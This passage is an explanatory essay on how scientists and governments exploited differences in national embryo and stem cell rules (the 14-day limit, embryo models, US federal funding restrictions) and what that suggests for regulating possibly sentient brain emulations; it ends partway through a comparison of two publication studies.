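# Regulatory arbitrage in embryo and stem cell research and its lessons for brain emulation oversight

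## What is regulatory arbitrage, and what would a brain emulation gate be?

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that a looser rule, or none, applies to it. The term comes from finance, where banks book business in whichever country or legal form lets them hold the least capital. Countries also disagree about what researchers may do with a human embryo, and for decades biologists, cells and patients have crossed borders because of it. The same problem may arise with whole-brain emulation, the attempt to use data on the structure and activity of a particular animal or human brain to build a computer model that reproduces its workings. Some philosophers think such a model might be able to suffer. If they are right, there is a case for requiring researchers to get approval before they run one, but researchers could take their work to a country without that requirement.

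Regulatory arbitrage can take three routes. The simplest is to move the work. For example, a biologist whose country forbids making human embryonic stem cells (cells from an early human embryo that can become any cell type in the body) can take a post in a country that allows it. The second is to split the work so that each step is lawful where it happens. A company might alter an embryo's DNA in a country that permits this in the laboratory, then begin the pregnancy in a country with no rule on the matter. That would be heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that a resulting child can pass the change on. The third is to relabel the work. Where the law defines an embryo as the product of fertilisation, a team can avoid the embryo law by growing an embryo model, a structure made from stem cells that resembles an embryo but did not come from fertilisation.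 Jurisdiction shopping is a narrower term that means choosing a country or state for its rules. It covers moving and most splitting, but not relabelling, because a relabelled project can stay where it is.

Regulatory arbitrage differs from plain lawbreaking. The 14-day rule, which is law in some countries and a guideline in others, sets a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. A laboratory that secretly ignores the limit where it is law commits an offence, and the remedy is inspection and prosecution. With arbitrage, an inspector can find everything and still have no offence to charge, so stricter enforcement achieves little. The legislator has to redraw the definition or pass an extraterritorial rule, which binds people or organisations for what they do outside the country that made it. The line between arbitrage and lawbreaking is not always clear, since a new label is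 sometimes a bluff, and if a court rejects it, the project was unlawful all along.

### Emulation and welfare

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes brain emulation as copying the function of a biological nervous system into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model of its physiology from the scan, and run the model so that its internal causes and effects follow the same pattern as the original's. They would also need to simulate a body and surroundings, because a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to. The raw materials are therefore data and compute, meaning the processors, memory and data centre capacity needed to run a model. The best-known kind of data is the connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Birch (2024) points out in *The Edge of Sentience* that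 a connectome leaves out how strongly each neuron influences the next and how experience changes that influence, so it falls short of an emulation. The field is still at an early stage. One of its most advanced demonstrations is a fruit fly brain that the company Eon Systems ran in a virtual environment in March 2026, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026).

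The dispute over the welfare of emulated brains is largely about whether a mind is more like a storm, which a computer can simulate without making anything wet, or an old games console, which a modern computer can emulate well enough to play the games. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) relays an argument from Tyler Bancroft that supports the console comparison. Neuroscientists generally regard consciousness as a product of the brain, which processes information through the activity of its cells. Those cells obey physical laws, which a computer can calculate to any precision, so a computer can reproduce the activity and perhaps the consciousness with it. The step from brain activity to consciousness relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do rather than on what they are made of. The paper also reports Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may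 depend on the specific hardware of neurons, for instance on the way they convert information between electrical and chemical form. In that case, a model at the level of whole neurons could behave like a mouse and feel nothing.

Birch does not try to settle this. He uses the term sentience for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a system a sentience candidate when the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient to identify welfare risks and design precautions. He counts insects, zebrafish and mice as candidates. If an emulation of one of them produced the behaviour that made the living animal a candidate, Birch would count the emulation as one too. Its behaviour would in one respect be better evidence than a chatbot's. A language model's fluent talk of pain shows little because the model has learned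 from an enormous body of human writing how people describe their feelings, whereas an emulated mouse would have had no such training. Birch nevertheless expects people to dismiss the mouse because it could not pass a conversational test or otherwise impress them.

An emulated person could at least complain, but would be vulnerable in ways no ordinary adult is. Chomanski stresses that anyone with access to the machine could erase, alter or secretly copy such a person. The person might also have no control over the hardware they need to survive. An emulated animal would be vulnerable in the same ways. Because software is easy to copy, one badly treated emulation can become many.

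### Two principles for acting in doubt

Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, sometimes called the principle of assuming the most. Researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, until there is good reason to think otherwise. An experimenter who would give a living mouse an anaesthetic should give the emulated mouse the equivalent. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it, so it is "better safe than sorry". He had modest precautions in mind, either virtual painkillers or models that leave out the pain system. Habit is another reason to begin early, because once a laboratory has classed its simulations as morally unimportant, it is easier and less work to keep treating them that way.

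Sandberg's principle can give an emulation no more protection than the original gets. Birch raises this objection to a similar proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who would extend to possibly conscious AI the legal protections that other sentient beings have. The main American statute, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, as Chomanski notes, so parity with it would give emulations of those animals no protection. Sandberg's principle survives the objection as ethics, since we may owe the living mouse more than the law grants it, but it fails as a template for legislation. It would also carry every difference between national animal laws into the new field, so an emulation's protection would depend on where its server was located.

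Emulations can also undergo things that animals cannot. An emulated mouse can be copied, for example, and nobody has had to decide whether deleting one of two identical mice is killing. Treating a human emulation like its biological counterpart may create obligations that nobody can meet. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* imagines a computer virus that makes an emulated person schizophrenic or anorexic. It quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to let the biological counterpart die, it is wrong to switch off the emulation, so a laboratory could accumulate "patients" whom it can neither cure nor delete.

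Under Birch's run-ahead principle, measures to regulate sentient AI, a category in which he includes emulations, should at any given time go further than current technology alone would justify and cover the risks of where the technology may credibly go next. One reason is that sentient AI could arrive without warning. People outside the Manhattan Project had no chance to discuss rules for the atomic bomb before it arrived, and secretive commercial research could produce the first sentient software in the same way. The other reason is that large-scale suffering is easier to prevent than to undo. Birch compares it to intensive chicken farming, which governments could have halted in the 1950s far more easily than they could dismantle it now.

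Birch acknowledges that the main difficulty is scope. A rule that covers only research with a clear path to a sentience candidate misses the large language models that people argue about, but a rule that covers everything that might qualify takes in nearly the whole AI industry. The difficulty is smaller for emulation, because copying a sentient animal's brain neuron by neuron is one of the clear paths on Birch's list. The principle still leaves open how far ahead rules should run and how strict they should be. Open borders also make it harder to apply, because the further a rule runs ahead of any demonstrated harm, the easier it becomes for another government to think it needless and welcome the teams it displaces.

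### The gate and its model

A review gate is a point that a research programme may not pass without outside approval. A programme that plans to emulate fruit flies, then zebrafish, then mice might face a gate before each new species, and others before it connects a model to a virtual body or runs many copies at once. At each gate, the team would explain what it intends to run and why, how it would recognise distress, and what it would do if it found any. An independent panel would then approve the plan, attach conditions or refuse. Staged review allows the decision about what an emulated mouse is owed to wait until the panel has seen the records from the fly and zebrafish emulations.

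The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial experience or knowingly risks it. A gate is milder, and close to the alternative Birch suggests, a licensing scheme tied to a code of practice. The code would require a written rationale that weighs risks against benefits such as replacing animal experiments, evaluation by an independent panel, immediate publication of any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal, and openness about the number and type of sentience candidates the work creates.

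Chomanski also thinks an outright ban would forgo benefits and might feed a black market, but he doubts that panels would work. He warns that people with money or prestige at stake may capture a licensing body. He also finds little solid evidence that institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects, protect those subjects, partly because nobody has agreed how to measure it. He would prefer a market in which emulated people earn incomes and hire competing agencies to defend them. He concedes that this will likely fail for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, and proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf as a fallback. Since animal emulations are likely to come first, some form of outside review is the more practical starting point. But his doubts about panels apply even if nobody moves their research to another country.

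As of December 2026 no country is known to regulate whole-brain emulation by name. The nearest laws concern data about living people. Chile gives information derived from brain activity a distinct constitutional status, as Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists four American states, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut, that treat neural data as a special category of personal information. Such laws might restrict the scanning of a human volunteer, but not of a mouse, whose connectome is nobody's personal information. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology and the advice on "neuro-AI" that the European Commission's ethics advisers issued in September 2026 are guidance rather than law. The legal status of an emulation is also unclear. *A Computational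 Systems Framework for AI-Mediated Identity and Human Continuity* (Tirkey, 2026) compares the United States, the European Union and India and finds that existing legal mechanisms still organise personhood mainly around biological existence. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, complains of a regulatory gap, but it recommends privacy, security and transparency rules and controlled trials, with nothing on the welfare of the emulated mind. There is therefore no gate to evade yet, and the first country to build one will create the difference in rules that makes arbitrage possible.

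Embryo research is the usual model for emulation oversight because there is no emulation law to study. People who agree on every biological fact about a two-week-old embryo still disagree about what they owe it, and better neuroscience may do as little to settle the argument over emulations. An emulated fish, like an embryo, cannot speak for itself, though this similarity does not extend to emulated humans. The researchers are also few and can move. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a single team's departure would shift a noticeable share of the field.

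Embryo research is a limited model for brain emulation. Animal research is closer where suffering is concerned, and Birch takes his licensing scheme from it. He also observes that legislators could relax the 14-day rule considerably if it existed only to protect embryos that might feel something; the values behind it have little to do with sentience. Embryo research is therefore useful less for its moral reasoning than for its evidence of how scientists, companies and governments behave when neighbouring countries set different limits.

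### Leakage

To judge whether a gate survives that behaviour one needs a measure, and climate policy supplies it. When a carbon tax drives a steelworks abroad, economists call the displaced emissions leakage. For research rules the definition is:

leakage = harmful activity the rule causes elsewhere ÷ harmful activity the rule prevents at home

Suppose a country's gate stops 40 harmful emulation runs a year, and 10 runs of the same kind start abroad as a result. Leakage is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, and the gate has prevented a net 30 runs. At a leakage of 1, the gate would only have moved the harm abroad. Above 1, it would have increased the total harm, which could happen if the new host country let teams run more emulations than they had planned at home, or run them without painkillers.

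The top line counts only runs that the rule causes to happen abroad. It excludes runs that a foreign laboratory would have carried out anyway, even if they closely resemble the ones that stopped. This makes leakage hard to observe, because nobody sees what would have happened without the rule. Splitting counts only to the extent that the harmful step moves abroad. If a team scans brains abroad but still runs every emulation behind the gate at home, leakage is zero. Relabelling at home reduces the bottom line and leaves the top line unchanged, because the gate prevents nothing when a team renames its emulation a "neural simulation" and carries on. A gate can therefore show little leakage abroad while doing very little good.

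## How do national embryo rules differ?

A British scientist with the right licence may fertilise a human egg purely for research, while a German scientist who did the same could go to prison for up to three years. Differences this large can make it worthwhile to move. The table compares five countries' rules on the points that would matter most to a team deciding where to work.

| Country | May scientists use embryos? | May they create them for research? | How long may embryos grow? | Who approves? | Maximum penalty |
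|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, with a licence | Yes, with a licence | 14 days, by statute | A national regulator | 2 years' prison for unlicensed work, 10 for passing the time limit |
| Germany | No | No | No research period | Nobody can | 3 years' prison |
| United States | Yes under federal law, if the money is private; some states forbid it | As for use | No federal limit; 14 days by professional guideline | The institution's own committee | None under federal law; varies by state |
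| China | Yes | Yes, including by cloning | 14 days, by ministerial guideline | The institution's ethics committee | None in the guideline |
| Australia | Surplus IVF embryos, with a licence | By fertilisation, only in narrow exceptions; by other methods, with a licence | 14 days, by statute | A national licensing committee | 5 years' prison for unlicensed use, 15 for passing the time limit |

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, the HFEA complains that it cannot fine a clinic and can only suspend or remove its licence, which it says is often out of proportion to the fault. In the debate itself, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, the fertility doctor Robert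 Winston said that a leading embryologist in his laboratory gave up embryo research after one harsh inspection, which he blamed on jealous inspectors. This is only his side of the story, but it shows that a scientist who dislikes the licensing system may leave the field rather than the country.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, also from 1990, does not provide for research licences. It forbids fertilising an egg for any purpose other than starting a pregnancy, and using an embryo for any purpose other than preserving that embryo. Under a separate act of 2002, however, German scientists with a permit may import embryonic stem cell lines that foreign laboratories derived before May 2007. They can therefore work with cell lines whose derivation would have been a crime in Germany.

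The United States has no general federal ban on privately funded embryo research, but since 1996 Congress has withheld federal money from work that destroys embryos. Louisiana and South Dakota restrict or forbid embryo research, while California has funded embryonic stem cell work, so an American team can look for more permissive rules without leaving the country.

China's rules date from 2003, when two ministries issued ethical principles for embryonic stem cell research. The principles permit research on surplus and cloned embryos but forbid placing a research embryo in a womb. They list no penalties, but implanting cloned or gene-edited embryos has been punishable under the criminal code since 2021.

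The 14-day figure appears in four of the five rows, but its legal force differs between countries. A laboratory that kept an embryo growing for 15 days would commit a crime in Britain or Australia. In most American states this would not be a crime, though the laboratory would depart from a long-standing professional guideline and might find its paper hard to publish.

### Why 14 days?

Scientists studied human embryos before 1978, but regulators paid no attention, according to *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* (Holm, 2025). That changed with the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Governments then had to regulate IVF and the embryo research doctors needed to improve it. In 1979, an American ethics board suggested limiting this research to the first 14 days of an embryo's development. A British committee under the philosopher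 Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

The biological reason for the 14-day limit is the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 14 or 15 and marks the future head-to-tail axis. Until then an embryo can still split into twins and has no trace of a nervous system. Warnock acknowledged that biology did not dictate the number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". The British limit is 14 days or the first appearance of the streak, whichever comes first, and time spent frozen does not count. An inspector can therefore check compliance largely from the laboratory's records.

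The rule was also a political compromise. Holm describes two camps that formed in the abortion debates of the 1960s and 1970s. One held that an embryo has no moral standing because it lacks the features of a person, such as self-consciousness, a view that would permit any serious research. The other held that an embryo's potential to become a person gives it much the same standing as an adult, which would rule out nearly all research. Most countries adopted rules that fit neither view. Holm calls this an "incompletely theorised agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for a settlement that each side can accept for its own reasons while still rejecting the other's.

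For its first 26 years in British law, the 14-day rule placed almost no constraint on research, because nobody knew how to keep an embryo developing in a dish much past the point when it would normally implant in the womb, about a week after fertilisation. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos to 12 or 13 days, then destroyed them to stay within the limit. In a commentary quoted in The Verge Today's *Cambridge rockefeller university human embryo study ethics limit*, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues conceded that the rule had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it".

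The 14-day rule is weak evidence that countries can hold a common line. Until 2016 it prevented hardly any research, so there was hardly any research to drive abroad and no leakage to measure. The rule's long life shows that a simple limit is easy to agree on and copy while it doesn't block work scientists want to do. Evidence has only begun to emerge on whether such a limit survives once scientists want to cross it.

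### The push for 28 days

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, rather than because of technical limits. Late in 2024 the HFEA recommended allowing scientists to apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024), HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson called the period after day 14 a "black box" and hoped that research on it would help to explain early pregnancy problems and congenital disease. To allow this research, Parliament would have to change both the 14-day limit and the rule that stops research when the primitive streak appears.

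Supporters of 28 days have also looked for a new biological marker. An article summarised in Briefly's *Human embryo research* proposes the closure of the neural tube, the structure along the embryo's back that later forms the central nervous system. The closure is visible, and the stages of interest come before neurons and sensation arise. This marker would tie the limit more closely to a concern with sentience than Warnock's did.

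Other bodies have also moved towards relaxing the 14-day limit on embryo culture. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines carry weight where there is no statute, removed culture past 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports that an international group of experts has since proposed a "roadmap" to the same limit. In a British consultation, most participants supported some extension or modification of the rule if regulation stayed robust, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*.

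The British government has not followed, and at the end of 2026 the limit is still the one Britain adopted in 1990. In July 2025 a health minister said in a written answer that the department had no current plans to extend it (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In June 2026 another minister told the Lords that the legislative programme was too full to reform the 1990 Act in the current session. Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, had asked only for a power to extend the limit by statutory instrument, which would not require a whole new act. The Nuffield Council planned to publish a review of the rule in autumn 2026 that would set out the options without advocating one. On 3 December, its *Public dialogue* page still offered nine fictional audio scenes exploring three possible futures for the rule.

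If one country with strong laboratories extended its limit to 28 days while others stayed at 14, the limit itself would for the first time give scientists elsewhere a reason to relocate. The change would also test how far the 14-day consensus had depended on nobody gaining from leaving it.

### Is an embryo model an embryo?

Scientists who want to study the third and fourth weeks of development need not wait for the law to change. They can grow structures labelled as embryo models rather than embryos. Cave (2025), in *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures*, dates the first such models to 2018 in mice and 2021 in humans. Some are partial, such as a recent model of a section of trunk at roughly day 28, with the tissue that becomes the spinal cord and the blocks that become muscle and bone. Others imitate a whole embryo at a particular stage, such as the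 blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the womb. Models of the blastocyst, called blastoids, let scientists study why so many pregnancies fail at implantation.

Whether the embryo laws apply to a blastoid or a model trunk depends on how each country defines an embryo.

| Country | Legal definition, shortened | What decides the matter | A blastoid | A model trunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
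| United Kingdom | "a live human embryo" | The statute does not specify | Outside, on the current reading | Outside |
| Australia | A fertilised egg from its first division, or an entity from "any other process that initiates organised development" that could reach the primitive streak stage; in both cases, up to eight weeks | Origin, or the capacity to reach about day 14 | Probably inside | Probably outside |
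| Netherlands | A cell or connected group of cells with "the capacity to develop into a human being" | The capacity to become a person | Arguable | Outside |

As Holm points out, the British definition of "embryo" is circular. This is the result of a legal dispute over cloning. The 1990 Act originally referred to an embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later cloned Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an emptied egg. An anti-abortion group, the ProLife Alliance, argued in court that an embryo made this way had never been fertilised and so fell outside the Act. The High Court agreed in November 2001, which left human cloning without a regulator, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law to stop anyone implanting a cloned embryo. Higher courts then reversed the ruling, holding that Parliament had meant to cover live human embryos however they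 were created. In 2008 Parliament dropped fertilisation from the core definition, which has since defined an embryo in terms of itself.

A paper from the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, sets out two arguments lawyers have used to fill the gap: embryo models differ physically from embryos, and they cannot develop into a human being. Both arguments depend on the present state of the science. The paper mentions models with a heartbeat and traces of blood, and every improvement in the technique weakens the first argument. The HFEA accepts for now that models are not the same as embryos, but a court could disagree, and the Nuffield Council warns that a lawsuit could effectively halt British research.

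Australia's definition is the most carefully drafted of the three, and a blastoid seems to meet each part of it. A blastoid is a discrete entity with a human genome, and it comes from a process other than fertilisation that starts organised development. The definition also requires the potential to reach the primitive streak stage, which even an entity that could reach day 14 and no further would meet. A model trunk contains tissue from a later stage but lacks the organisation of a whole embryo, so it fits the definition less well. After a team at Monash University made some of the first human blastoids, Australia's licensing committee decided that they were legally embryos. Scientists could still apply for a licence, but according to the Nuffield Council the decision has "effectively halted" the research in Australia.

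Holm thinks the Dutch definition plausibly covers some models too. This claim is harder to defend, because the Dutch test is the capacity to become a human being, and Cave notes that the models so far stop developing and decay after a few days. But an ordinary embryo also dies in a dish, and this doesn't show that it lacked the potential to be born. Holm compares potential to the fragility of a champagne flute, which is still fragile when packaging keeps it from breaking. A blastoid might likewise have a capacity that it cannot show in a dish. Only transfer to a womb would settle the matter, and advocates of regulation want to forbid that experiment most of all. The nearest evidence is from 2023, when a team in Shanghai transferred monkey blastoids to eight females. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus developed. Present models therefore probably fall outside the Dutch definition,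 though no laboratory could prove it for a human model.

Germany, the strictest country in the first table, has one of the clearest gaps. Its Embryo Protection Act covers a fertilised egg and any cell taken from an embryo that could itself develop into an individual, so it does not cover an embryo model grown from reprogrammed skin cells. The American funding ban is broader, covering fertilisation, cloning "or any other means". But it applies only to an "organism", so the dispute is over whether an embryo model is one.

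Even where embryo models fall outside embryo law, some of the cells used to make them are regulated. Cave explains that in Britain, embryonic stem cell lines must go into a national bank whose steering committee oversees their use, and that tissue law covers reprogrammed cells until a laboratory has established a line from them. Regulators thus have some control over what goes into a model without deciding what the finished structure is.

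### One regime or two?

Cave, a law professor who chaired the Nuffield Council's working group on the subject, wants separate rules for embryos and embryo models. She distinguishes a model, which imitates some aspects of an embryo, from a replica, which would reproduce one closely. In her view, everything laboratories make today is a model. She expects that some project could eventually produce a replica, perhaps by accident, and that the point at which a model becomes a replica will be hard to predict or define. Rules written in advance could help prevent that from happening. More controversially, she argues that even a replica need not always come under embryo law.

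The case for regulating present embryo models separately from embryos is strong. The Nuffield Council argues that embryo law would be disproportionate for models and would probably miss the ethical problems peculiar to them. It can cite Australia as an example of the effect on research. The Council proposes that Parliament declare models and embryos legally distinct, forbid anyone to place a model in a human or animal womb, and set up a supervised trial of lighter rules. BioNews' *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* reports that the Council also wants to prevent the creation of models that can feel pain or have awareness. For now, British laboratories have a voluntary code from 2024. The Council's report from the same year, *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, describes embedding that code as the first of three stages leading to a statutory scheme.

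Holm objects that Cave would have the law treat replicas and embryos differently although nobody could tell them apart, which he considers incompatible with any attempt at consistency. The British regulator, the HFEA, justifies special rules for embryos by their potential, which sets them apart from all other human tissue. This reasoning supports Holm, because a replica with the same potential has the same claim to those rules, whatever cells it came from. A defender of Cave could reply that origin matters for other reasons, since an embryo usually comes from two people who hoped for a child and had to consent to its use, while a structure grown from a skin sample does not. That reply justifies different consent rules, but it does not explain why a laboratory should be free to grow replicas, but not embryos, past day 14.

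But Holm's own account weakens the demand for consistency. If embryo law is a compromise without an agreed principle behind it, nobody can say with authority which similarities ought to count. Even the 14-day limit is hard to apply to embryo models, because they have no moment of fertilisation from which to count and may develop at a different speed. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (2018) offers a way round this by describing the rule as covering 14 days or the equivalent stage of development. That works for a model of the whole embryo, but a model of the trunk that starts at the equivalent of day 20 would break the rule as soon as it formed. The ISSCR has struggled with the same problem. In 2021 it reserved its closest scrutiny for "integrated" models, which contain both the embryo and its supporting tissues and might realistically develop further as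 a whole. It dropped the distinction in 2025 and now recommends oversight for all three-dimensional models and a ban on growing any of them towards viability.

### Origin and capacity

Defining an embryo by its origin makes the rule easy to apply, since the laboratory's records show whether anyone fertilised an egg. The definition fails once somebody finds another way to make the same thing, as happened in Britain with cloning and may happen in Germany with embryo models. A definition by capacity covers what people care about however it was made, but a regulator then has to establish that capacity. Small changes to a model make this harder. Holm points out that it is unclear what counts as the same model, and so how far a laboratory can alter its recipe before earlier findings about the model's potential no longer apply.

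A law on brain emulation would face the same difficulty. If it covered software built from a brain scan, a team could avoid it by training a network on recordings of a brain's activity until it behaved like that brain. Covering any system able to suffer would require a test that nobody has. Australia's definition combines the two approaches, using origin for ordinary cases and capacity for the rest, and it did prevent relabelling. But it put a blastoid that met the capacity test under the same regime as an embryo that could become a child. Lighter conditions for such cases might have closed the gap without stopping the research.

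## What happened when the US withheld stem cell funding?

Congress withholds federal money from embryo research through the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which it renews each year as a condition in the law that funds the health department. The amendment bars federal money for creating human embryos for research, and for research that destroys or discards embryos or knowingly puts them at more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb.

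The stem cell field therefore depended on private money from the start. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells with money from the biotechnology company Geron (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012). This raised the legal question of whether federal money could pay to study the cells once private money had paid for the step that destroyed the embryo. The health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, advised in 1999 that it could, because a stem cell is not an embryo. In effect, the government had split the work at the point where the embryo is destroyed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, published guidelines in August 2000 and invited applications.

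George W. Bush took office before the NIH had awarded any of these grants, and his administration froze the applications. On 9 August 2001 he announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not on any line derived later, whoever had paid to derive it. The policy did not restrict private, state or local money. Bush argued that taxpayers should not encourage further destruction of embryos. Rabb's reading had still given some encouragement, because private laboratories could keep deriving new lines for federally funded scientists to use. The fixed date removed that encouragement, and Germany's cut-off date for imported lines works the same way.

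The policy produced the first federal grants for work on these cells. In 2005 this work received about $24 million of the roughly $550 million the government spent on all stem cell research. But most of the eligible lines were contaminated by the mouse cells they had been grown on, so few were of much use for developing treatments. Scientists generally thought the newer lines were more promising and looked for other funding to study them.

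### How laboratories kept working

Scientists with federal grants could still study new lines if they worked in a physically and organisationally separate laboratory. That could mean buying a second set of incubators and microscopes because federal grants had paid for the first. Several Harvard professors kept separate laboratories for this reason. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. That was roughly twice what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, though the institute also studied other stem cells. Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Cornell each received private pledges of more than $10 million. Precise totals are hard to find, but Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for the field roughly matched federal funding in the years after the announcement.

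Some states also funded stem cell research. In November 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds over about ten years and created an agency to spend the money, giving priority to work the federal government was unlikely to fund. At $300 million a year, that was more than twelve times the federal figure for 2005. Opponents' lawsuits delayed the sale of the bonds until 2007. New Jersey was the first state to pay out research grants, in December 2005. By one estimate the states provided $250 million in 2007, but Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the money states had approved had gone to research grants by then.

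*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan et al., 2015) examines how state funding affected publications. Until about 2007, output followed similar paths in states that funded the research early, later or never. It then climbed in the early states, which included California and Massachusetts, and declined in states without a programme. California accounted for 30% of American papers in the field and Massachusetts for 12%. Both already had strong laboratories, so the funding explains only part of their lead, but the timing of the divergence suggests that it contributed.

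American researchers could also get around the restriction by working with foreign partners. A team in Israel or Britain could work with a new line while its American collaborators did complementary work at home. This is the splitting form of regulatory arbitrage. It was limited in practice because only a handful of laboratories abroad knew how to isolate the cells and keep them alive, and their governments generally had less money to offer than American funders did.

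### What oversight did private work escape?

To qualify for federal money under Bush's policy, a stem cell line had to come from a surplus IVF embryo whose donors had given informed consent and received no payment. By refusing to fund other research, the government gave up its easiest means of setting terms for it. Privately funded laboratories did not have to meet the policy's conditions, and their proposals did not go through the NIH's scientific review.

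Privately funded work was still subject to state laws, and many universities sent it through the same ethics committees as federally funded work. In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that every institution set up a special committee for embryonic stem cell research and observe the 14-day rule. The recommendations were voluntary, but universities widely adopted them. California added its own conditions through Proposition 71, which required the new agency to write consent rules and set a time limit for taking cells from embryos, initially 8 to 12 days.

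The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also kept its authority over treatments, whoever paid for them, though a separate budget rider now stops it from reviewing attempts to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Geron planned to inject cells derived from embryonic stem cells into people with spinal injuries, but the FDA put the trial on hold in 2009 after cysts appeared in treated animals, and the first patient did not receive the cells until October 2010. Privately funded researchers could avoid federal conditions on how laboratories obtained embryos, but the FDA still reviewed what they gave to patients.

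### How much research did the country lose?

Furman and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without the policy. They began with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that a June 2001 NIH report had treated as seminal, and counted how often papers published up to 2007 cited them. They used the corresponding author's address to determine whether a citing paper was American.

A falling American share would prove little by itself, because other countries were investing more in science generally. The researchers therefore made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American laboratories had pioneered both fields in 1998, both spread abroad at similar rates until 2001, and no new policy affected RNA interference. Nor could a laboratory easily swap one line of work for the other. In simplified form, the calculation is:

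effect = (US growth ÷ foreign growth, in stem cell citations) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth, in RNA interference citations)

Growth here is the level after the policy divided by the level before it. A result of 1 would mean the policy made no difference, and 0.6 would mean American output was 40% lower than expected. The researchers estimated the effect with a regression that also adjusted for each paper's age and its general tendency to attract citations.

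US stem cell research output was an estimated 35 to 40% below the expected level from 2002 to 2007. The shortfall was nearly 59% in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

The decline began too early for the August announcement to explain it. American output in 2001 was already about half the expected level, and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues point to uncertainty around the 2000 election and the freeze on applications, and accept that uncertainty may have discouraged researchers more than the policy itself did. Even this explanation leaves little time for an effect on 2001 publications, since nobody knew until December 2000 that Bush had won.

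At the 25 leading American universities, the average shortfall was about 33%, and output recovered almost completely after 2003. Elsewhere in the country, the average shortfall was about 46%, and output recovered only partially. Papers by Americans alone fell the most, while papers with foreign co-authors dropped in 2001 and showed no further effect. Furman and colleagues' interviews with scientists suggest that the policy most hurt institutions that relied on federal grants and could not easily raise private money.

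The estimated shortfall depends heavily on which papers are used for comparison. When the researchers compared the 16 papers with others from the same journals, they found a similar decline and recovery. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells, only 2002 and 2003 showed a clear American shortfall. They regard this comparison as unsuitable because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds. But switching should have raised American output on the other cells and made the shortfall look larger. The smaller gap therefore leaves some doubt about the headline figure of 35 to 40%, though every comparison shows a shortfall in 2002 and 2003.

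### Can both studies be right?

Vakili and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched a large database of scientific journals and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They compared the authors' countries with those for papers on other stem cell research and RNA interference, counting a paper with authors in several countries towards each country.

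| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with permissive policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with constraining policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

These figures start in 1999, or 1998 for RNA interference. The American share of other stem cell research is 31% if the count starts in 1980. With either starting date, American scientists had at least as large a share of the restricted field as of the unrestricted ones.

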